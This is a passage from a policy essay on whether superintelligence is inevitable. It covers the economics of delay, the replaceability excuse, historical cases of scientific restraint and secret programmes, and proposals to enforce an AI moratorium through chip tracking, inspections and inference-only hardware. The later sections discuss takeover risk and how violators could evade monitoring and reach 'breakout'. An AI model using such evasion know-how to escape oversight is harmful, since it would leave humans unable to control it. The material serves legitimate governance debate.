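Suppose 60 of a parliament's 100 members would vote for a moratorium on superintelligence if they expected it to pass. Only 20 of them would vote for it if they expected it to fail, because the other 40 don't want to annoy industry for nothing. The moratorium will then pass if everyone expects it to pass and fail if everyone expects it to fail, even though the members' opinions of superintelligence are the same in both cases.

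Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, argues that people take the arrival of AGI as given when it is a choice. He doesn't think a pause on all frontier development is feasible yet, and suggests that governments agree in advance on which warning signs would trigger one. In the comments on his essay, Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, objected that even this concedes too much. She wrote that calling a moratorium unrealistic makes it more so, because what is realistic depends partly on what the public asks for. The parliament example shows how she could be right, but confidence that a moratorium can pass helps only if enough members would ever vote for it, and 30 would not be enough.

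Belief in inevitability can also help companies hire. Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to "accelerate the inevitable". Drago thinks the invitation reveals doubt, since people who truly believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything. That isn't quite fair, because someone can consistently try to hurry an event that is certain to happen. Barnett and colleagues want full automation sooner because they expect it to cure diseases and make people rich. Their recruiting does show, though, that they think staff affect the timing.

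Barnett himself had given a different account of AI companies in the discussion of Sharpe's essay, five months before the Mechanize essay appeared. He denied that the companies were trapped in a race they would all prefer to stop. He argued that they already had strong reasons to take extinction into account, since it would kill their own founders and staff, and that they moved quickly because they disagreed with others about the size of the risks and benefits. He understates how much of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in the companies. But if he is right that beliefs about risk determine how fast the companies move, better evidence about risk could change their speed, which is hard to reconcile with a future that is "already written".

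According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that the industry should rethink the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. But a company can reject inevitability in public and still act as if it believed in it. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang didn't say Meta would slow down or ask the government to step in.

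### What a delay is worth

The economics writer Noah Smith accepts that people can delay superintelligence but thinks the delay would be too short to matter. In the Noahpinion essay *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he calculates that halving the rate of AI progress would move an intelligence explosion from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. He calls these delays "small potatoes", especially for people who expect a catastrophe. Only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and he agrees with Vinge that this is impossible, although he thinks people could manage a slowdown if they were frightened enough.

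This argument fits a habit of thought Grace describes, in which people who can't delay something forever treat a shorter delay as if it were zero. It is better to estimate what a year's delay would be worth. Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people, and another year of safety research would reduce this to 9%. That year would save 80 million lives on average.

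Waiting also does harm, as Barnett and colleagues rightly emphasise. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, and there is a 90% chance of getting a safe one, a year's delay would mean about 27 million more deaths. On these numbers, the delay would still save a net 53 million lives. It would stop being worthwhile if a year of research reduced the risk by less than about a third of a percentage point. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would make even a tiny reduction in the risk much more valuable.

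If each year helped equally, Smith's five years would save about 265 million lives. But his stronger objection is that safety research couldn't keep up once an explosion had begun. If so, people would have to do the useful research beforehand, and extra time before the explosion would be worth more, provided methods developed on weaker systems still worked on stronger ones. If they didn't, the extra years would delay the catastrophe without saving anyone from it. A slowdown would also achieve little if it slowed safety research equally, as it might if researchers needed newer models to study.

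### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

People also use inevitability to justify their own decisions, arguing that abstaining changes nothing because someone else will do the same work. Hinton consoled himself with this replaceability argument, which he called the "normal excuse."

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that the world would be better without this research, but says, correctly, that somebody else would do it if he didn't. Glover pointed out that a hired assassin could say the same thing, so anyone who accepts the excuse will find it hard to reject it in other cases.

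Glover also considered people who say that their own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. They later feel uneasy about this, so on the next raid each bandit takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that we should count tiny fractions of a harm even when nobody could perceive them.

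The same goes for tiny delays. Suppose 10,000 equally productive researchers need ten more years to build superintelligence. If one of them leaves and isn't replaced, the others need about nine hours longer. At 53 million lives a year, that delay is worth about 53,000 lives. If her employer replaces her with someone who is 90% as productive and who wouldn't otherwise have worked on AI, the delay shrinks to less than an hour and is worth about 5,300 lives. These figures are unreliable because they depend on every assumption behind them, but they show how "almost no difference" can still be a large one when the stakes are this high.

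The delay would be smaller if chip supply limited progress more than the number of researchers did, and larger if she were exceptionally good. Drago argues that top AI researchers are very hard to replace. He reports that Meta offered one of them a billion dollars and, when he refused, reportedly had to add another $500 million. But Meta may have been paying to get ahead of its rivals. Moving a researcher between companies doesn't change the number of researchers in the field, so a high salary is stronger evidence of his value to Meta than of his effect on when superintelligence arrives.

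A whole laboratory can make much more difference. Suppose five laboratories work independently, and each has a fixed chance of succeeding in any month and would take 20 years on average. The first success then comes after four years on average (20 ÷ 5). Without one of the laboratories, it comes after five years (20 ÷ 4), a year later. With ten laboratories, losing one would delay the result by less than three months. Real laboratories also read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, so their successes tend to come close together. If the leader is only three months ahead, its departure may delay the result by little more than that.

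The effect of leaving also depends on which laboratory leaves. Suppose an unusually careful laboratory has a one in four chance of finishing first, and would have an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did, compared with 12% for the others. The overall risk is then 11% if it stays and 12% if it leaves. If its departure also delayed the technology by a year, and safety research in that year lowered the risk by one percentage point, the two effects would cancel and the laboratory would have no clear reason to stay or leave.

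The same problem arises for countries. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, argued in the discussion of Sharpe's essay that if the United States slowed down alone, China would catch up and both would have less time for safety in the final stage. A commenter called Larks gave three ways this could be wrong. China might get far enough ahead that it could be careful, it might relax and pause as well, or it might slow down because it had been copying American models. Shulman partly agreed with the point about copying but still expected the gap to shrink. Although he objects to one country stopping alone, he supports an agreement between the two governments.

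### Laboratories founded on the argument

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two men and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that December, and the email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models describes the company's position as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

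Glover's scientist claimed only that he was no worse than whoever would replace him, while both companies claimed to be better. But unlike a scientist who takes a job that someone else would have filled, a new laboratory doesn't keep anyone out. Google didn't close its AI teams when OpenAI opened, and OpenAI didn't stop when Anthropic's founders left. Each new company added a competitor, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more competitors usually make the race more dangerous when the competitors know how strong they are.

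A new laboratory could still do more good than harm if it discovered better safety methods or persuaded its rivals to adopt higher standards. Anthropic can reasonably claim to have done some of this, since its fellowship programme produced the study in which AI agents corrected ten kinds of fault. But anyone who trusts themselves more than their rivals can justify starting a laboratory this way, and each one started on those grounds gives the next founder another rival to distrust.

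Drago thinks that several choices accelerated AI before it was economically viable, including OpenAI's founding, Google's decision to publish the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT. Barnett and colleagues' estimate about GPT-4 suggests that somebody else would have built such a model fairly soon, because the necessary compute already existed, though nobody can know exactly how soon. But if another company would have taken even two years longer, Altman's prediction that AI was going to happen anyway would have been correct, and OpenAI would still have left the world two fewer years to prepare.

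## Dangerous research that was stopped, slowed or continued in secret

Curiosity and rivalry don't always lead people to carry out dangerous research, even when it is possible and attractive. Biologists have paused several kinds of experiment, and most countries that could build nuclear weapons have chosen not to. But the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

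### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment, and in April 1974 he met seven other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research more broadly.

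They published an open letter that July. According to *Trust in Science*, they asked for a temporary halt to experiments that would put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that copies itself, or combine such DNA with DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

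The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk, including sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders that still prohibited a few kinds of experiment. As researchers gained experience and found no sign of the harm they had feared, NIH loosened the rules, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special precautions.

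The moratorium placed only a small burden on each scientist. It covered only some experiments, it was due to end after a conference, and nobody who obeyed it would lose a discovery to a rival who also obeyed it. Even so, some researchers resented the burden of precautions from the start. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that at an earlier Asilomar meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale said that people who believed in their mission of controlling cancer should "accept some risk".

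Commercial interest didn't break the moratorium either. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique while it was in force, in November 1974. But in 1977, when several teams were racing to clone the commercially valuable gene for insulin, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco committed a minor breach of the rules by using carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material.

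This is good evidence that scientists can put caution ahead of curiosity for a few months. It is weaker evidence that they can sustain a long halt. The danger turned out to be smaller than they had feared, so nobody found out whether they would have kept the strict rules for decades.

### Flu viruses that spread more easily

In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. About 60% of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the virus rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to know which mutations to watch for as signs of a coming pandemic. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape or that someone would copy the work.

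In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause and later extended it to about a year. The pause delayed further experiments but didn't keep the methods secret, because both teams published them while it lasted. The researchers who had called the pause ended it because they decided that the benefits justified continuing and that several governments now had adequate rules.

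The next pause came in October 2014, when the US government, after accidents with dangerous germs in its own laboratories, stopped funding experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. A funder can do this without a new law, but only for research it pays for. The government exempted some projects, and in December 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review, under which it later approved new work by Fouchier and Kawaoka.

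In May 2025, President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly meaning work that makes a germ more harmful or more transmissible. He gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, and they missed the deadline. American policy has changed direction several times since 2012. Experts still disagree about whether the experiments prevent pandemics or risk starting one.

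### Children with edited genes

An edit to an embryo's DNA can pass to all later generations. By 2015, leading scientists had agreed that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and had broad public support. When the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues reviewed national policies in 2020, they found that 75 countries prohibited such pregnancies and none explicitly allowed them. Grace considers this a notable example of restraint because countries barely pursue the genetic modification of people, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement with one another to avoid it.

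The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui broke the norm in 2018 by editing embryos to make the children resistant to HIV. He announced the birth of twins that November, and a third child was born later. He had expected admiration, but scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made such work a specific crime.

The norm failed to prevent the births, partly because the work was cheap and easy to hide. Several foreign scientists knew something of He's plans but didn't raise the alarm publicly. The punishment may have been more effective, since nobody is known to have repeated what He did. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos for pregnancy, but his government called this premature and he didn't go ahead.

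Companies are now challenging the norm more openly. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. Another company, Manhattan Genomics, has similar aims, and both say they will do laboratory research first. Three gene-therapy organisations had called in May 2025 for a ten-year international moratorium. Demand has been modest so far, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by testing their embryos and choosing a healthy one. The norm would be much harder to maintain if companies could offer parents taller or cleverer children.

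### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might be unable to attack it.

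In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants worldwide. They thought nobody could build them for at least ten years, and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it would be safe. Some of the scientists had the relevant skills, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. In 2025, scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where to set limits, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium.

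Adamala's decision is a counterexample to Oppenheimer's claim that a scientist cannot stop. The decision gave up little profit, as would a ban on mirror cells, because chemists can make mirror molecules for drugs without making a living mirror cell. It is harder to agree on intermediate steps, such as making a mirror ribosome, the machinery that would build mirror proteins. A mirror ribosome would be useful to drug makers, but it would also bring a mirror bacterium closer.

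### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Physicists faced a similar choice in 1939, with much less time. German chemists had just split the uranium nucleus by hitting it with neutrons. If each split released enough new neutrons to split further nuclei, a chain reaction could power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted his colleagues to keep results on this question from Germany. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs what happened from their letters and telegrams.

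Szilard first approached Fermi, who was working at Columbia University in New York. Fermi replied "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality. But in March, after both men's experiments had detected the neutrons, Fermi agreed to delay his paper because most of the group wanted to. Szilard's friends then won support from leading physicists in Britain and the United States. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was visiting America, also agreed despite his doubts. Under the plan, scientists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date and hold back publication, so that nobody would lose credit for being first.

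The plan needed the cooperation of Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, which had already published the news that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Joliot refused to hold back its next result. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees of little standing. If others published first, he might lose the money he needed to develop nuclear power. He thought the secret would reach Germany anyway. A mistaken American news report, which credited a Washington laboratory with his group's discovery, made it look as if the pact had already been broken. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, attributes the refusal mainly to a single early publication, but Weart's evidence shows that Joliot had several reasons, most of which involved distrust.

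The pact collapsed in April 1939, when Joliot's group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Within weeks, scientists in Britain and Germany were urging their governments to investigate.

In 1940 the physicists tried again to keep their results secret, and succeeded. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but a senior colleague persuaded him. German scientists measured carbon's absorption badly, rejected it, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In June, as German troops overran France, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him every paper on nuclear fission before printing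 it. Within weeks American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive results, and the government had played no part in the decision.

Scientists gave up publication, which many of them valued highly, once the danger was obvious and a few journals could enforce the agreement. They continued the research but hid it from an enemy, and several of them went on to build the bomb. Szilard's second attempt shows that a scientific community can control what it reveals, and that rivalry can readily support secrecy while speeding up the dangerous work.

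### The nuclear states that never appeared

During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy said there were indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have nuclear weapons by the end of 1964, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). Only five nations had tested a nuclear weapon by that date. In 1963 he warned that 15 to 25 nations could have them by the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

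Kennedy was repeating expert opinion. Yusuf (2016), in *Nuclear Futures*, describes the spread of nuclear weapons as one of the most closely studied and most poorly forecast questions in international security. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* reports his finding that an overwhelming majority of studies from 1949 to 1964 treated their spread to more countries as inevitable. One reason was that experts expected technical obstacles to matter more than political ones. As the technical obstacles fell, experts assumed that countries would build whatever they could.

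Most countries decided the bomb wasn't worth it. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to protect allies that didn't build one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed its non-nuclear members not to acquire nuclear weapons, and after India's test in 1974, exporters tightened their controls on nuclear equipment. Countries that cheated risked sanctions or attack, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Over time, most governments also came to see the bomb as something a respectable country doesn't need.

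The forecasts may have been wrong partly because people acted on them. Kennedy used his to argue for treaties, and both superpowers worked to prevent the world he described. Predicting that something is inevitable can discourage people from resisting it, as in the example of the divided parliament, but it can also frighten them into acting.

This restraint limited who had nuclear weapons much better than it limited what their owners did with them. The existing nuclear powers kept building, and at the end of the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union together had about 57,000 weapons. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, estimates that the world had about 12,187 in January 2026 and says all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals.

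### Forgetting how to build a bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, dispute the common claim that nobody can uninvent a technology. They argue that building a bomb takes practical skill that, like riding a bicycle, nobody can fully write down. If designers retire without training successors, that skill is lost, and a later generation would have to reinvent it.

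MacKenzie and Spinardi found evidence for their argument in the programmes that tried to copy the first American bombs. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description in 1945, but Soviet physicists still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project had taken, partly because they had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. Britain took longer still, even though it had scientists who had worked on the American bomb. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, MacKenzie and Spinardi add that only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the United States.

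An American experiment in the 1960s is evidence against this. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how a weapons laboratory asked young physicists with no nuclear weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified information. They produced a credible design in about three years, but they didn't have to make the materials or build the device, where the lost skill would matter most. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that someone willing to take short cuts could put together a crude bomb fairly quickly.

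A long halt can therefore slow a restart, but it probably can't prevent one. This would apply only partly to AI. Engineers who train frontier models also have unwritten skills that could fade during a moratorium, but a finished model is a file, and anyone who had kept a copy could run it without knowing how to train one.

### A treaty and a secret programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, without waiting for other countries to do the same. His advisers thought such weapons were unreliable and added little for a country with nuclear weapons. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. It came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*,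 point out that individual scientists organised the Asilomar restrictions, while states organised the convention.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union set up a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat to expand its weapons programme. At its peak the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

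This is the strongest historical case for pessimism about agreements between rival states. A major power broke the treaty for about 17 years after it came into force, with the help of thousands of scientists. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives this as the best example of a government doing something widely condemned because it thought it could do so in secret.

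Rivalry didn't make both sides cheat, however. The United States suspected Soviet violations and publicly accused the Soviet Union after Sverdlovsk, but didn't resume its own biological weapons programme. Its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, so falling behind in biological weapons did it little harm. A state that expected a rival's superintelligence to disarm it couldn't accept falling behind nearly so easily.

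### Lists of technologies people didn't build

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), written for the law site Verfassungsblog, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveyed technologies that people delayed or abandoned. In his account, states considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, was never built. In the early 1990s, the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

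Many of Maas's cases had little to do with danger. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Bureaucratic quarrels delayed the Soviet Union's long-range missiles. Maas suggests that electric cars declined in the early twentieth century because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. He has collected about 160 candidate cases and says many still need much more analysis.

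AI Impacts uses a narrower definition. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three:

- Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by reducing global warming, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented even small experiments.
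- Several countries have banned nuclear power or regulated it so heavily that few companies build plants. Safety rules have made American plants about ten times more expensive to build.
- Drug companies could have tested covid vaccines sooner by deliberately infecting volunteers, but the first such trial came only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

The sums are large enough to show that even a very valuable technology isn't always built at once. Korzekwa mainly questions whether anyone in particular could have collected the money. A cooler planet benefits everybody, so no company can charge for it, whereas AI companies sell subscriptions.

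Social norms accounted for much of the restraint in these cases, and norms can change quickly. For years, few climate scientists would discuss reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. Then the respected chemist Paul Crutzen wrote about it in 2006, and within two years the number of papers on it had increased more than twentyfold.

We can't tell from either collection how often restraint succeeds, because both were compiled by looking for successes. If there were 160 real cases of restraint, the success rate would be 80% if people have faced 200 dangerous but attractive technologies and 8% if they have faced 2,000, and nobody has counted how many they have faced. The investigated cases may also be unusually clear. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* labels everything else on its list, from airships to nuclear explosives for construction, as plausible but uninvestigated.

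Maas argues that people also underestimate how often states give up technologies, because they remember the weapons states built and mostly forget the ones states rejected. When people do notice an abandoned technology, they tend to assume it could never have worked. This is a fair point, but secrecy makes restraint seem more common than it is. In 1978, a researcher listing weapons that states had given up could reasonably have included Soviet biological weapons, although the program was continuing in secret.

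A fairer test would start with a list made before the outcome was known. In early 1963, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China and Israel had them by then. India and South Africa got them later, and South Africa then gave them up. The list missed Pakistan and North Korea. Half of the countries McNamara named never built the bomb, which is a much better record than most experts expected, but a ban on superintelligence would need to be far more effective.

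### Where AI fits

The table gives rough judgments about each kind of research at the time when people were deciding whether to restrain it.

| Research | Cost | Capable actors | Visibility | Expected profit | Was the danger agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Low | Dozens of laboratories, rising fast | Low until publication | High, but years away | No |
| More transmissible flu, 2012 | Low | A few dozen laboratories | Low until publication | Small | No |
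| Edited children, 2018 | Low | Many laboratories and clinics | Low until birth | Moderate | Mostly |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | High | None yet | Moderate | Small | Mostly |
| Nuclear weapons, 1960s | Very high | A few dozen states | High | Little money, much military power | Yes |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Moderate | Many states | Very low | Little | Yes |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Very high | A handful of companies | High for data centres, low for the work inside | Enormous, and already arriving | No |

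AI resembles nuclear weapons in being expensive and involving few actors, both of which make restraint easier. It resembles recombinant DNA in that experts disagree about the danger while companies expect large profits from it. None of the other rows combines disputed danger with large profits that are already arriving, and no historical case shows people giving up such a technology for long. Maas finds that past restraint was also easier when a technology needed many years of work before it earned anything, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judges that these conditions are absent or weaker for AI.

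The most popular comparison is with nuclear weapons, but it has serious weaknesses. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has far more peaceful uses, lacks an ingredient as easy to control as enriched uranium or plutonium, and gains value gradually, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't. The last difference matters most for inevitability, because a country can abandon a half-built bomb without losing anything it was using, while partly developed AI is already a profitable product. The article allows that superintelligence might be different, because it could give its first owner a lasting advantage, but developers will pass through the profitable stages before they reach it.

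It is encouraging that biologists recognised the danger of mirror life at least a decade before anyone could create it, but no company depended on that work. AI researchers have issued similar warnings, but many of them now work for companies that are worth hundreds of billions of dollars because of the technology they are warning about. Recombinant DNA is also a poor guide to AI, because biologists could test the danger safely by checking whether weakened bacteria survived. Tests on weaker AI systems may not show what a superintelligence would do.

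Even after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do, it took about three decades, and further shocks such as India's nuclear test, to build strong controls. Biologists acted on recombinant DNA and mirror life before anyone had died, so a disaster isn't always necessary. But in both cases the people who gave the warning were the people who could do the work, and they largely agreed on what to stop. AI researchers are split on whether to slow down at all.

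Korzekwa raises a deeper problem with all these comparisons, which is that some kinds of restraint can tolerate more failure than others. Someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two power plants are about twice as bad as one. A world with nine nuclear states is much safer than one with 25, and He Jiankui's experiment harmed at most three children. But if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could disempower everyone, a system that stopped all but one developer would have failed completely.

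## How a limit on AI development could be enforced, and where it would leak

Supporters of a limit on superintelligence need a way to find every capable developer. Ideas and finished models are easy to hide, but the chips that train frontier models are expensive, specialised and very hard to make.

One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine travels in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss, according to *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by the Berkeley researchers Barry Eichengreen, Will Fithian and Wesley Holliday. *AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a $400 million sale is much easier to trace than a $40,000 one. A country that wanted to build its own machines would first have to master the optics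 and the lasers, each of which has its own suppliers and specialists.

Training also needs a large site. Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably spent four to six months training GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips in a data centre larger than Central Park. If each chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, 100,000 of them use 150 megawatts, as much as a small city.

People disagree about whether a government could hide such a data centre. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, another LessWrong post, argues that governments should control chip production because data centres are easy to hide and chip factories aren't. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that states could find every dangerous data centre, because dangerous training with the methods of August 2025 took so many chips. The two arguments may apply to data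 centres of different sizes. A site with 1,000 chips would use only 1.5 megawatts, as a large hospital might, but it would need about 40 years to do a job that takes 100,000 chips five months. A site small enough to hide is therefore too slow to matter, as long as training methods stay roughly as they are.

### From counting chips to punishing a breach

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted a treaty that covers each step of enforcement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.

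The treaty bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. This is strict enough that it would have banned the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

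Owners would have to report their chips. Some would lie, so governments would also use sales records, electricity use, spies, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Fithian adds that businesses already report expensive computers to the tax authorities because doing so saves them a lot of tax. Nobody would be allowed to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

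Inspectors would then check what the chips in monitored sites were doing. They would first have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). Training usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas separate copies of a finished model can run with little communication between them. For now, inspectors would have to take measurements inside the data centre. According to If Anyone Builds It, remote checks could be enough if manufacturers designed new chips to allow them. Developers could use only approved methods in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

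AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a more intrusive check called Wholesale Lab Inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of compute use. They could check compliance with rules that can't be verified by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. The inspectors would also see most of the secrets of companies in a rival country.

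If a country broke the rules, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Carlsmith thinks any such agreement may have to be backed by the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes. He suggests that countries could deliberately build approved data centres where others could easily attack them.

The coalition would have to act within what the LessWrong post calls "breakout time", a term from the Iran nuclear deal for the time a violator needs to get from an open breach to something dangerous. A government that threw out the inspectors and took over 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days, which gives rival governments little time to agree on a response. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Destroying the chips and the factories could extend the breakout time to a decade or more, but they left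 this out of the treaty so that people could keep using existing AI and governments would be more likely to sign.

### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and Holliday, published a working paper on a "hardwired" pause. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. The pause would last about ten years. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want it, provided each can verify the other's compliance.

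Running a model, called inference, only requires reading its parameters, while training also requires changing them repeatedly. A chip can therefore run models without being much use for training them. An inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs, and its makers could also set it up to run only approved models.

The most extreme version is a chip with a single model etched into it. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes an existing one, the HC1 from the Toronto start-up Taalas, which can run only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The company claims it produces about 17,000 tokens (fragments of text) a second for each user, though nobody had tested this independently. Llama 3.1 8B is tiny beside a frontier model, so the HC1 doesn't show that the idea works at the necessary scale. Few customers want such a chip now because models go out of date so quickly, but customers would have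 more reason to buy one during a pause.

The hardwired pause should become easier to enforce over time, because inspectors would no longer have to watch every chip closely once most chips couldn't train dangerous AI. The early years would be harder, because governments would have to find and monitor the huge stock of existing chips that can train it until owners replaced them. Fithian is optimistic about this because a country would have to cheat on a large scale. He compares it to stealing the Louvre's entire Renaissance collection rather than the *Mona Lisa*, and says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. He admits that the tools for checking what chips are doing will take some time to become reliable.

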